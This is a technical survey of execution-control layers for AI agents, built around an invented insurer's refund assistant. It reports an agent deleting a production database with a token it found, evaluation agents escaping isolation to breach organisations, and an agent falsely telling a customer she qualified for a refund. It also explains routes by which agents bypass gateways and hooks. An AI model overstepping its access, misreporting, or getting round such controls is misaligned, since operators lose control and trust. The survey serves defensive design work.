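# Non-bypassable execution-control layers for AI systems and the signed records they produce

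## The idea of a layer that every AI action must pass

An execution-control layer is a component between an AI model and the things the model can affect. The operator (the organisation that runs the AI system) decides which operations need protection. The layer checks each of these operations against a policy before it runs, then allows it, changes it, holds it for human review or refuses it. In many designs, the layer also writes a signed record of each decision, often called a "receipt", so that later tampering can be detected.

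Computer-security engineers have long used the term "reference monitor" for a checkpoint that every access to a protected resource must pass. The idea has only recently been applied to AI systems, and the vocabulary has not settled. *AgentWard* (2026) uses "Execution Control Layer" for the last boundary between an AI agent and its environment. Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, write of an "execution boundary", and Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, writes of an "Action Authorization Boundary". These are preprints, and both Fatmi and Wu's group are affiliated with companies in the field, so their claims about how much such a layer is needed deserve some skepticism.

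Interest in these layers comes from the fact that models now operate software as well as produce text for people to read. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, argues that the security boundary has therefore moved from what models write to the tools they use. An operator can withhold a bad sentence before anyone reads it, but a bank transfer is harder to reverse once it has been made.

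### One refund of 180 euros

Suppose an insurer runs a claims assistant on its website. The assistant makes 1,000,000 model invocations a day, or nearly twelve a second on average. A model invocation is one request to a model together with the reply. The assistant can also issue refunds of up to 500 euros through a payment service. This insurer is invented, but real insurers already automate similar work. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of the company's German pet-insurance claims were processed fully automatically in 2025. It also describes software agents that handle food-spoilage claims in Australia, where 95% of claimants ask for no more than 500 Australian dollars. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a human review at the end of the Australian process, whereas the invented assistant pays small refunds without one.

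A customer writes that the insurer charged her premium of 180 euros twice, and asks for one payment back. Her message goes to the harness, the program that calls the model and runs the tools named in the model's output. The harness sends the model her message, the insurer's instructions and a list of tools, including one that looks up payments and one that issues refunds. The model outputs a call to the payment lookup tool. The harness runs the lookup and calls the model again with the result. The model then outputs a few lines of structured text containing the name of the refund tool, the amount of 180 euros and the customer's account.

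No money has moved yet. OpenAI's *function calling* guide leaves the next step to the developer: "When the model calls a function, you must execute it and return the result." So the harness turns the model's text into a request to the payment service, which transfers 180 euros. The harness then invokes the model a third time with the outcome, and the model writes to the customer that her money is on its way.

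A layer can sit at either of two boundaries on this route. One is between the insurer's software and the model, where the layer receives every prompt and reply. It can keep medical details from reaching an outside model and remove a refund request from a reply before the harness acts on it. But it cannot control what the harness does afterwards. The harness might misread the amount, retry after a timeout and pay twice, or pay without any model reply.

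The other boundary lies between the model's proposal and its effect, here directly in front of the payment service. Wu and colleagues define their execution boundary as the last point at which the system can still deny a proposed action before something happens outside the system. A layer there receives the concrete request to pay 180 euros to this account, however the model or harness produced it, but it may have no access to the conversation. Errico wants the layer to collect that context during the session (the user's original request, earlier actions, data the agent has read), because two harmless actions can add up to a harmful one. An agent may have permission to read customer records and to send e-mail, but sending an e-mail directly after reading the records may leak them.

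### Proposal, admission and effect

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), a preprint from the security company ZAST.AI, divides an action such as the assistant's refund, which people describe as one event, into three. A proposal occurs when the model outputs a candidate action. Admission occurs when a control authorises that action in an exact form. The effect occurs when the receiving system changes something in the world, here when 180 euros leave the insurer's account.

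Proposal, admission and effect do not always occur together. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a case from τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, in which a customer wants $989.70 for a returned tablet sent to his Mastercard. The agent agrees, but he had paid with a gift card, and the shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in his profile. A gate outside the model blocks the refund and returns the reason to the model, so the refund is proposed but not admitted. If the payment service is down, a refund can be admitted but not take effect. If the harness or a forgotten script sends a request directly to the payment service, a refund takes effect without being admitted, which the layer exists to prevent.

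A less obvious failure occurs when the layer approves one action and the system carries out a different one. In Zheng and Yang's example, a gateway approves a payment to a merchant identified only by an alias. A later component looks up the alias and fills in an attacker's bank account. The operation is still a payment transfer and the component's signature on it is valid, so checking the operation type or the signature doesn't reveal the problem. The insurer would have the same problem if the layer approved "180 euros to the account on file" and another program supplied the account number. Wu and colleagues therefore want the layer to judge the final action, with every parameter filled in, rather than the plan or customer request that led to it.

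The separation also lets a designer stop relying on the model. Zheng and Yang assume in every test that an attacker already controls what the model proposes, perhaps through instructions hidden in an uploaded invoice, and they count harmful effects rather than harmful proposals. They also say that this kind of layer does not establish that the task itself was right. If the insurer's data wrongly show that the customer paid twice, even a flawless layer still allows the 180-euro refund.

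### The parts such a layer uses

A proxy is a program that receives a request meant for another program and passes it on. If the harness sends its refund requests to a proxy, the proxy can read the amount and the account and decide whether to forward them. A proxy that checks requests is often called a gateway. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a commercial gateway that intercepts every agent action sent through it and evaluates the action outside the agent's code. However, a gateway governs only the tools routed through it (*aiAuthZ*, 2026). In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect. The plain gateway design in their analysis reliably checks one of them, the tool call that travels through the gateway over the web protocol HTTP.

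The proxy gets its decisions from a policy engine, a program that checks a structured request against a set of written rules and returns a decision. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example very close to the insurer's. A rule in Cedar, AWS's policy language, permits the refund tool if the user is "John" and the amount is below $500. The engine denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that permits it. The engine applies rules as written, including mistakes. The stated requirement in this example is "$500 or less", but the rule tests for less than 500, so John cannot refund exactly $500. The engine also doesn't enforce its decisions, so a denied request can still go ahead unless another component, such as the proxy, blocks it.

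An access credential is a secret, typically a long string of characters, that a service accepts as proof that the sender may use it. The payment service in the example transfers money for any program that presents the insurer's credential, so a stray credential is dangerous. In April 2026, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment. It searched the code, found a token in an unrelated file, and used it in a single call that deleted the company's production database and backups. The case illustrates Fatmi's complaint that identity systems govern who may act but not whether a particular action should run. A designer can respond by giving the credential only to the layer, or by having the payment service require a permit, a short-lived signed authorisation for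 one exact action.

The remaining two parts serve the record. A cryptographic hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The common function SHA-256 yields 256 bits whether the input is one refund request or the insurer's whole archive. Changing 180 to 181 in a request produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second input with the same fingerprint. Anyone who kept a request's fingerprint can therefore check later whether a request they are shown is the same one. Listing the same amount and account in a different order also changes the fingerprint, so Fatmi's design rewrites every action into one standard form before it computes the hash.

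A public-key signature shows who produced a statement. The layer holds a private key and publishes the matching public key. It uses the private key to sign "refund, 180 euros, allowed", together with the time and the account. An auditor with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those words, and the check fails if someone has since changed 180 to 1,800. The auditor cannot produce such a signature herself. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) instead uses shared-secret codes, which the program that runs the tools attaches to each result using a key that the model does not have. These codes work well for catching a model that invents a tool call, but anyone who can check a code can also forge one, so they are poor evidence between parties who distrust each other.

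Zheng and Yang point out that a valid signature identifies the signer but doesn't show that the signer had the authority to approve this step, or that the account number is correct.

### Why instructions, filters and logs do not do the same work

The insurer could instead write "never refund more than 500 euros" into the instructions that accompany each prompt. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) credits prompting with a lower base rate of violations, but nothing outside the model enforces the instruction. *The Agent Knew* (2026) reproduces a simulated case in which an agent cancelled a travel booking although none of the conditions for cancellation in its policy held. The agent falsely told the customer that she qualified for a full refund because she had booked within the last 24 hours. The conversation would therefore mislead anyone who later read it as a record.

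Content filters screen a model's inputs and outputs for abuse, personal data or signs of an attack. The sentence "I have refunded 180 euros to your account" passes any such filter, even if the money went to the wrong account. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) places filters between the user and the model, and execution governance between the model's proposals and the company's systems. These roles can overlap. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, one of the toolkits the paper discusses, also offers checks on execution, and a filter that reads the refund call's arguments and can block the call is effectively an execution-control layer, provided the call cannot reach the company's systems another way. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that when the checks sit inside the agent, an agent that can write code can in principle write code that avoids them.

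Monitoring comes too late to stop the 180-euro payment, and it often records the wrong thing. In Errico's example, security software logs an "API call" when the important event is that an agent e-mailed customer data to an outside address. Toyoda and colleagues describe the same trade-off at a lower level. A monitor in the operating system's kernel observes nearly every action of the agent's processes, but it doesn't record their content. It would show a connection to the payment service but not the sum. Volume is also a problem. Brian Kuan, a developer of logging software, said in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* article that the July 2026 intrusion at the model-hosting company Hugging Face involved roughly 17,600 agent actions over five days, and that investigators could retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

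A deeper weakness of ordinary logs is that the harness usually writes them about itself. *Hearsay* (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. The study then added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding assistant, so that every entry carried a hash of the one before. The experimenters made aider omit the model's reply in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification all 28 times, because it protects entries only from later changes and these were false from the start. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. This is decent evidence for moving the recorder out of the harness, though it comes from one harness and from faults the experimenters chose.

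### Two separate promises

An operator who installs an execution-control layer promises that no protected action will run unchecked and that every action that passes the layer will leave a signed record. People tend to conflate these two guarantees because one component can provide both.

The insurer could make the layer impossible to bypass without keeping signed records. For example, a proxy could hold the only credential for the payment service, refuse every refund above 500 euros and log its decisions in a text file that any administrator can edit. No refund could bypass the proxy, but a year later the insurer could not prove to a regulator what the proxy decided about the 180-euro refund, or which version of the rules it applied.

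A layer could also keep good records without controlling anything. Kuan's halo-record is a small package that sits inside an agent and records its tool calls, model calls and approvals in a hash chain, so that anyone who checks can see later edits. It does not block payments, and, as Help Net Security notes, an operator who alone holds the chain can delete records and reseal the rest. Other products put the signer in the path of the agent's actions. *Notarized Agents* (2026) lists a proxy from the company Attested Intelligence that signs a record for every tool call that reaches it over the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

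The signed records are complete only if no action bypasses the layer. If 4,000 refunds go through the layer in one day and one more goes around it, the auditor receives 4,000 records with valid signatures and no sign of the other refund. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* makes the general argument that leaving out an action changes neither the audited party's signed entries nor an independent checkpoint of those entries, so both still verify. Its remedy requires independent records that would show any violating action, and it gives a gateway that no action can bypass as one example of what else would be needed.

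Whether such a gateway exists depends on the insurer's own systems. Fatmi lists non-bypassable enforcement among the guarantees of his architecture, while Wu and colleagues treat it as an assumption about each deployment. Their caution seems right, because a specification can require every refund to pass the layer but cannot ensure that no old script on the insurer's network still holds the payment credential.

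## What "non-bypassable" means and what it requires

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Many of them wrote their own programs, so the designers had to assume that an authorized user might try to seize control of the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building such computers around a reference monitor, which checks every reference by a program to other programs, data or devices against a list of what that program's user may do. The hardware and software that do the checking must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

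Because the computer must always invoke the check, Anderson counts any program that runs with checking suspended as part of the security mechanism, so it too must resist tampering and be small enough to verify. His example is GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, even while it worked on a user's behalf. Treating the operating system as part of the security mechanism would have meant verifying 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which was far too many. Likewise, if the insurer with the claims assistant lets a nightly job issue refunds without going through the layer, it has to examine that job as closely as the layer itself.

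In security engineering, "complete mediation" is the rule that every access must pass a check. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) takes this principle from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder and adds that mediation is complete only if the agent has no way to act without passing the check.

### A definition in terms of a graph

We can define the property exactly using a graph of the insurer's systems. Each caller is a point, including the harness, every employee, every scheduled job and anything else that might start an operation. Each protected operation, such as issuing a refund, is also a point, as is each system in between. The layer is one point, or several if it runs in several copies. An arrow runs from one point to another if the first can make the second act. The layer is non-bypassable if deleting it leaves no route along the arrows from any caller to any protected operation. In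 symbols, let $G$ be the graph, $L$ the layer's points, $C$ the callers and $P$ the protected operations. Then $G - L$ contains no directed path from $c$ to $p$ for any $c \in C$ and $p \in P$.

An arrow means that one component can cause an effect, which requires more than a network connection. For example, the harness may be able to connect to the payment service but have no arrow to it, because the service rejects any request that lacks the layer's credential.

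A crash has roughly the same effect as deleting the layer. If the harness then falls back to a direct connection, the layer was never non-bypassable, because that path existed all along. A layer that meets the definition therefore fails closed, meaning that refunds stop while it is down. Zheng and Yang state as a proposition that if even one reachable path to a protected kind of effect avoids the checkpoint, their guarantee fails for that kind of effect, however well the checked path works.

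Before anyone can draw this graph, the operator has to settle the perimeter (which callers and systems the graph includes), the list of protected operations, and the threat model. The threat model covers what callers might be able to do, such as steal a credential or obtain administrator rights, and so determines which arrows exist. Anderson (1972) noted in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* that different uses, environments and threats produce different models of a secure system.

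Recent work on agents mostly accepts that a control is non-bypassable only within a given scope. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies Anderson's criteria to AI agents and concludes that a check outside the model is non-bypassable only for the path it covers. *AgentKernel* (2026) claims "scoped complete mediation", which covers only an agent's use of models, tools and data stores, and holds only if the agent has no other access to them. Wu and colleagues require anyone who claims to follow their specification to state which effects are protected and which components can produce them. In a product description that gives none of these details, "non-bypassable" has no definite meaning.

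### Three ways to reach a model

Suppose the insurer puts a gateway between its software and an outside model provider, to keep customers' medical details out of prompts. The claims assistant reaches the model through this gateway. An employee in a hurry pastes a claim file into a program on her laptop that calls the same provider with her own API key, a credential she pays for herself. A colleague has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can copy, and runs it on his workstation. The insurer might make any of these claims:

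| Claim | What breaks it | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Every model invocation by our staff and software passes the gateway. | The employee's own key and the open-weight copy | No |
| Every invocation from our office network to an outside provider passes the gateway. | The employee's own key, unless the network blocks direct connections to providers | Yes, once the network blocks them |
| Every invocation charged to our company account passes the gateway. | Nothing, if only the gateway holds the account's credential | Yes |
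| Every refund passes the layer in front of the payment service. | Nothing, if no laptop or workstation can make the payment service pay | Yes |

The claim about the company account is true but could mislead a customer, whose medical details may still be in the employee's prompt. If the insurer wants to protect those details, it should control access to customer files rather than the use of models. A layer in front of the customer database would check the employee's request for the file, but it couldn't stop her from retyping what she read into her own phone.

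Refunds are easier to protect than model invocations because only the payment service can move the insurer's money, whereas anyone with a copy of the parameters and a suitable computer can run an open-weight model. Blocking a provider's address doesn't stop someone from running such a model on a workstation. To prevent that, the insurer would have to control which programs run on every machine inside its perimeter, and even then it could claim that the control is non-bypassable only within that perimeter.

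### Different calls with the same effect

"Customer records leave the company" is a harder operation to draw than a refund, because many programs can cause it. The insurer might check every use of the assistant's e-mail tool. But the assistant could also write the records into the address of a web page that it requests, or run a shell command (a text instruction to the operating system) that uploads them. Zheng and Yang call two actions effect-equivalent if they have the same effects:

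$$a \equiv_e a' \quad \text{iff} \quad \mathrm{Effects}(a) = \mathrm{Effects}(a')$$

They therefore advise operators to test which effects an agent can reach, not just which tool names appear in a register. When they switched off mediation in their prototype, 24 of 128 fault classes reappeared, as many as when they removed any other single safeguard.

Taken literally, this definition is too narrow for an operator. An e-mail and an upload don't have identical effects, and two messages that each contain half the records can do together what neither does alone. The operator has to group actions by the harm it wants to prevent. Even refunds have near-equivalents. If the assistant can edit a customer's bank details, and a scheduled job pays claims to whatever account is on file, the assistant can send money to the wrong person without using the refund tool. On the graph, that route runs from the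 assistant to the customer record, then to the scheduled job, then to the payment service.

No known method finds all such routes automatically. Zheng and Yang say their system doesn't infer every equivalent path and doesn't prevent leaks through allowed text or the timing of messages.

### Five premises and how they can fail

The argument that an operator can rely on the layer, because calls cannot skip it, has five premises:

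1. The operator has listed every protected operation.
2. Every interface to those operations passes the layer.
3. The parties under restraint cannot alter the layer.
4. The layer's decisions are correct.
5. No later change opens another route.

Strictly speaking, a layer with bad rules can still be non-bypassable. It would be of little use, though, so the argument should also show that the layer makes correct decisions.

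Effect equivalence makes the list of operations hard to complete. An operator who compiles it by going through the agent's tools will miss effects that none of the tool names suggests. I think it is best to start with the protected effect and identify every component that can produce it, as Wu and colleagues ask operators to do.

Few components can issue a refund, but almost any program with network access can leak data. To prevent leaks, the operator therefore does better to list what it permits and refuse everything else. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar default. When its monitor cannot determine what a capability allows, it assumes the most that the capability could allow, or rejects it. Refusing by default also blocks some harmless operations that nobody thought to permit.

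Even with a good list, large organisations have interfaces that nobody remembers. Wu and colleagues mention administrative interfaces, alternative tools and separately held credentials as ways around a layer that itself works perfectly. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) calls its version of the layer a broker, and has every interface that can change the infrastructure reject all credentials except the broker's. A forgotten script then fails whichever route it takes. This helps because an operator can usually count credentials more easily than routes. The operator must still confirm that every such interface rejects other credentials, and that nobody the layer is meant to restrain can issue new ones.

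An operator can use the graph definition to test for unmediated paths. In a test copy of its systems, the insurer switches the layer off and tries to issue a refund from the harness, the call-centre screen, each scheduled job, a developer's laptop and the payment provider's web console. Any refund that succeeds has taken an unmediated path. On the live system, the insurer can compare the payment service's refunds with the layer's approvals. Any refund without an approval bypassed the layer.

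*Governed MCP* (2026) shows why counting paths is worthwhile. Its author built an operating system for agents and at first claimed that all 123 paths from agents to the system were mediated. A rebuilt test program then found 59 paths, 43 of them mediated, and the author withdrew the claim. The author now claims complete mediation for two kinds of interface, while six paths through the system-call interface remain open. The author measured their own system, and the test program covers only synchronous paths, so it could miss a delayed route like the insurer's payout job. Still, the narrower claim is easier to believe than the original.

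Tests of this kind can refute a claim of non-bypassability but cannot establish it. Anderson pointed out that if a "tiger team" hired to break into a computer system fails, the system's security is still unknown. The operator also needs a structural argument, for example that the payment service accepts only one credential and that only the layer can read it.

Whether the restrained parties can alter the layer depends on who they are. *Ring-0 by Default* argues that only defences outside the model can be tamper-proof, but a coding agent can still change an outside layer's rules if it can edit the files that hold them. The insurer can move the layer to a separate machine, accept only signed rules, and use attestation, a hardware-backed statement of which code is running. These measures reduce the number of people and programs that could subvert the layer. The people who hold the signing keys,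 their machines and the keys themselves still belong to the trusted computing base, the set of things whose failure would break the guarantee. The insurer can reasonably claim that the model and the harness cannot alter the layer, but not that nobody can.

Correct decisions require both correct software and correct rules. *Ring-0 by Default* cites seL4, an operating-system kernel, as evidence that people can prove a small real mechanism correct. That evidence doesn't extend to a layer that relies on a second AI model for its verdict. That model reads the text of the action it judges, and an attacker may have written the text to sway it. A safer design uses the model only to refuse actions that the fixed rules would allow, so fooling it can't admit an action that the rules forbid. No comparable proof exists for the rules, so the operator can only narrow the claim from "this refund was right"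 to "this refund satisfied the written policy in force that day".

Later changes are a particular problem with agents, which can acquire tools, accounts and other agents while they run. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* treats the acquisition itself as something to control.

 

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* describes a broker that checks each new capability before the agent can use it, and refuses to activate it if the evidence about it is missing, inconsistent or out of date. Adding an arrow to the graph thus becomes a protected operation. But the design assumes only that every registered acquisition goes through the broker, so the broker does not check unregistered ones. Employees also open routes whenever they connect a new service or restore an old backup, so the insurer has to repeat its tests after each change. The count in *Governed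 MCP* comes from a single start of the system on 5 July 2026 and is weak evidence about any later version.

### The proof in *Governable AI*

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim in *Governable AI*. They offer a formal proof that their layer withstands an AI with unlimited intelligence and the worst possible intentions. In their main example, an AI drives a car by sending commands to a separate controller. A rule enforcement module on the controller checks each command against signed rules and replaces a forbidden command with a safe one, which may be a command to do nothing. Only this module may operate the steering and brakes.

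The security argument depends on these premises:

- The AI and the system it controls run on physically separate devices.
- The AI attacks only through software and networks, never by physically interfering with hardware.
- People can write a set of rules under which the module turns every command, in every state of the car, into an acceptable one.
- Public and private keys match one to one, verifying a signature reverses the signing, and two different inputs never have the same hash.
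- The module and the signing program behave exactly as specified.
- The controller loads the module, and the module loads its rules, only after checking signatures made over the genuine versions.

The premises about hashes and signatures imply that the loaded module is genuine and that the loaded rules, $qr$, are the intended ones. For a command $c$ and a state $s$ of the car, the module then outputs $\mathrm{rectify}(c, qr, s)$, which is always acceptable by the premise about rules. The proof therefore assumes good rules and faultless software, and shows that signatures stop an attacker from replacing either. Wang and colleagues explicitly leave the completeness of the rules out of scope.

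The premise about hashes is false as written. A function with outputs of fixed length must give some different inputs the same hash, and cryptographers assume only that nobody can find such a pair in practice. The proof would need to assume that the adversary has limited computing power, however intelligent it is. Wang and colleagues do rely on that limit elsewhere, when they estimate that guessing a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10<sup>47</sup> years, even if each of eight billion people contributed a 128-core processor.

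A more serious gap is that the theorem covers the module's output but includes no symbol for the brakes or any route to them, so it cannot show that a command reaching the brakes came from the module. Wang and colleagues argue for that separately, in prose. They say the AI runs on another device and cannot touch the wiring, and the controller's operating system lets only the module use the port to the brakes. The AI would therefore have to subvert the operating system, which they consider impossible because hardware-backed checks verify it at start-up. However, those checks detect changes to the operating system, not flaws in the genuine version, and the assumed adversary knows the source code and every vulnerability in it.

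The experiments do not close this gap. In one, GPT-4o-mini planned routes on small grids. Its success rate on the largest grid, seven squares by seven, rose from 10% to 100% when the module rejected illegal moves and requested new ones. This experiment tested the correction of mistakes rather than resistance to bypass. In the bypass test, a hostile program on the controller tried to open the file through which Linux exposes the car's controls, and the operating system blocked it. The published code recognises that file by its name, "secure_ctrl". A program with enough privileges on Linux can normally create a second file for the same device under another name, and the published check would not stop the program from opening it. Other parts of the controller might prevent this, but Wang and colleagues report no test of it.

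## Placing the layer on the only route

A layer can be made non-bypassable by putting it where every request has to pass. The usual positions are inside the agent's own program, in a helper program that controls its outbound traffic, in the operating-system kernel, at a network gateway, and outside the agent's machine altogether. A layer further out is harder to bypass but has less information. For example, code inside the insurer's claims assistant can read the whole conversation with the customer, while a firewall handles mostly addresses and encrypted bytes.

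### Inside the agent's own program

The simplest layer is a function in the harness that wraps the refund function. Python programmers call this wrapper a decorator. When the model outputs a refund call, the harness looks up the tool by name and reaches the wrapper first. The wrapper passes the amount and the account to the policy engine and runs the real refund function only if the engine allows it. Many agent frameworks (ready-made libraries for building a harness) offer a hook for this purpose. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists hooks in LangChain, CrewAI, Cursor and Claude Code, among others. The framework calls the hook regardless of what persuaded the model to request the tool, so the policy engine still checks a refund that a customer talked the assistant into requesting.

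A check in the harness has access to more information than a check anywhere else. Errico notes that code there can read the user's original request, the conversation and the agent's memory as well as the call itself. But the check runs with the same privileges as the code it restrains, so a plugin loaded into the same program can remove it, and so can any developer who can change the harness. It also misses every refund that starts outside the wrapped function, for example in a new tool that someone forgot to wrap. The problem is worse with coding agents, because the hook can inspect the text of a shell command but doesn't follow any new program the command may start.

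*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) treats interception at the agent's planner as best-effort. The theorem it proves about limiting agents' effects applies to a separate layer that receives the parameters of each effect, however the agent arrived at it.

### What agent frameworks check by default

An operator who adds no layer gets the framework's defaults, which mostly concern which tools the model may use. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public source code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the toolkit that connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All of them let a developer restrict the list of tools, but none by default checks the values in a call against a policy before running it. A check of data types would reject a refund amount that isn't a number, but it would accept any well-formed account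 number, including an attacker's.

To demonstrate this, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain applied the change in a simulated payment system. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own policy check, refused the identical call because the account wasn't on the operator's list. It also refused 48 hand-written evasions and 29 unauthorised attempts by an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal. An earlier version had accepted an amount of "NaN" (not a number) because a simple comparison with the ceiling didn't catch it. Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the check and the evasions, so these results provide little evidence about other attackers. The audit of the defaults is stronger evidence because anyone can compare it with the published code, but it doesn't cover checks that Stripe's servers may add.

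*Before the Tool Call* counts LangChain's callback as a blocking hook, but Mellafe Zuvic found that the callback's return value doesn't veto the tool call. Both could be right, because a framework can wait for a callback to finish and then run the tool anyway. An operator who relies on such a hook should check that a refusal stops the tool.

A related problem is that an approval prompt may pause only its own branch of the work. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six frameworks, five of which can pause for a human's approval before an action. In all five, an action scheduled alongside the pause in the same step still took effect. If the claims assistant proposed a refund and a confirmation e-mail together, the e-mail could go out while the refund waited for approval. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, all 577 effects in the same step as the pause went ahead, while none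 of the 694 scheduled later or behind the approval did.

Whether this matters in practice depends on how often models propose such combinations. On ten tasks Khan wrote for the purpose, GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. On the more natural tasks of τ-bench, models made their changes one at a time, so the gap did not appear, but injected instructions could reliably produce it. Khan also concedes that the frameworks' documentation only implies that everything stops.

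*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. It notes that a framework may support tool restrictions or approvals without enforcing any automatically, and that LangChain does not require a sandbox (a restricted area for running code). In the tests, explicit authorisation and containment controls prevented particular unauthorised operations once they were configured. Written instructions are a poor substitute for such controls. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of the rule files that agents load from their workspaces, in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

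### A gateway, and why it needs confinement

To install a gateway, the insurer changes a setting so that the harness sends tool calls to the gateway's address. The gateway checks each call, opens its own connection to the payment service and returns the result. The people who write the harness can no longer edit the rules, and one gateway can serve many agents. The gateway receives the tool's name and arguments in a structured form, but it has the customer's original request only if the harness sends it, and a compromised harness could send a false one.

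Anyone who can edit the harness's configuration can restore the old address, and the setting doesn't affect a program that never used it. Errico lists several things a protocol gateway doesn't cover, including direct web requests, raw database connections, local files and shell commands. Mellafe Zuvic writes that ScopeGate provides the same security inside the agent's program, beside it or at a central gateway, as long as every call with side effects passes through ScopeGate. But that condition is much easier to meet in some of these positions than in others, and the tests only covered ScopeGate inside the agent's program.

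A gateway therefore needs confinement, meaning restrictions that leave the agent no other way out. (The operator can also let only the gateway hold the payment credential, which the next section covers.) A common form of confinement uses a sidecar, a second program that runs beside the agent and shares its network connection. It works as follows:

1. The operator runs the agent and the sidecar under different user accounts.
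2. Firewall rules drop every outbound connection from the agent's account, except those to the sidecar.
3. The sidecar checks each request and sends permitted ones on under its own account.

A direct connection to the payment service now fails, whether the harness or a shell command attempts it. The sidecar can read a request only if the agent sends it unencrypted or the sidecar decrypts it. A process with administrator rights over the shared network can rewrite the firewall rules, so the agent must not have those rights. Staff can also deploy the agent without the sidecar.

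The sidecar misses whatever stays on the machine. For example, the agent might write customer records to a shared folder, and an unconfined backup program might later upload them. Khan's remedy for the approval problem, an external gate called SoundGate, has the same limit. It blocked every violation Khan had measured, provided that every effect had to pass through it. Khan used the kernel to enforce this for network traffic, but shared files and communication between programs on one machine need further restrictions. The *Hearsay* study also used network confinement. Shah and Kathrotia propose a detailed audit log for harnesses but list actions through unlogged side channels as an open problem.

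Confinement can also fail. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cyber-security evaluation had broken into Hugging Face in July. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

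### The operating-system kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that opens files, starts programs and sends network traffic for every other program. Programs use system calls to get these services. A layer in the kernel also covers shell commands and forgotten scripts on that machine, because they need the same services.

Linux has several mechanisms for this. With a system-call filter, the kernel checks each call against a list before carrying it out. A process cannot remove its filter, and any program it starts inherits it. The filter can read only the type of call and its raw arguments, so when a call refers to a file by name, the filter gets the memory address where the name is stored, not the name itself. A security module checks the request later, after the kernel has identified the file. eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel that can record events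 and, at certain points, refuse them.

The later check matters in one experiment by Lazer and colleagues. An agent receives permission to read a report through a link, but the link is redirected to a private file before the agent opens it. If the harness relies on its earlier check, the agent reads the private file. A security module would check the file that the kernel is about to open.

Errico objects to this position because the kernel cannot identify a refund. A kernel rule can block the payment service's address completely, but it can't allow a refund of 180 euros and refuse one of 1,800.

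*AgentBouncer* (2026) tries to supply the missing meaning from the user's task and the tool call. A prepared profile covers some system calls, and for the others a language model uses this context to decide whether each access is necessary and safe. The system reuses decisions for the rest of the run and can extend an approval from one resource to everything under a folder above it. This avoids repeated calls to the model, but one wrong approval may expose the whole folder. The language model can also allow actions, not just refuse them.

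Administrators can switch off a kernel layer, and so can an agent that gains administrator rights or exploits a kernel flaw. The layer also does not cover anything that happens on other machines.

### Outside the agent's machine

A hypervisor divides one physical computer, the host, into virtual machines, each with its own kernel. The host gives the agent's virtual machine a virtual network card and disk. To send a request, the agent's kernel writes data to the virtual card, and software on the host either forwards the data or blocks it. An agent that becomes administrator of its virtual machine can disable every check in that machine's kernel, but it can't change the host's rules. *Kairos* (2026) also places its monitor on the host, with no other channel out of the agent's isolated environment. A firewall on the office network works similarly for network traffic, and a separate team can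 manage it.

The people who run the host or the firewall can still switch these controls off, and an attacker could exploit a flaw in either. These controls provide the least information about network traffic, usually just addresses and byte counts. Neither covers activity that stays inside the virtual machine, and the office firewall also does not cover an employee's phone on a mobile connection.

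The insurer can get both properties by combining positions. The host lets the assistant's virtual machine connect only to the gateway, which reads and checks the refund. To get past the check, the agent would have to break out of the virtual machine, find a mistake in the host's rules or get a bad request through the gateway. Errico likewise recommends layers, with the kernel as a backstop for a gateway or library.

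### Hosted and self-hosted models

Where the model runs makes a large difference to a layer that checks model invocations, but a layer in front of the payment service works the same way regardless.

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so every call from the insurer's systems crosses the network. The firewall can let only the gateway connect to the provider and block connections to all other outside addresses unless someone has approved them. The gateway removes medical details from the prompt and makes the encrypted connection itself. It cannot control what happens afterwards. If the provider runs tools on its own servers, such as a web search, the requests to those tools don't cross the insurer's network, and the provider's reply is the gateway's only evidence of them.

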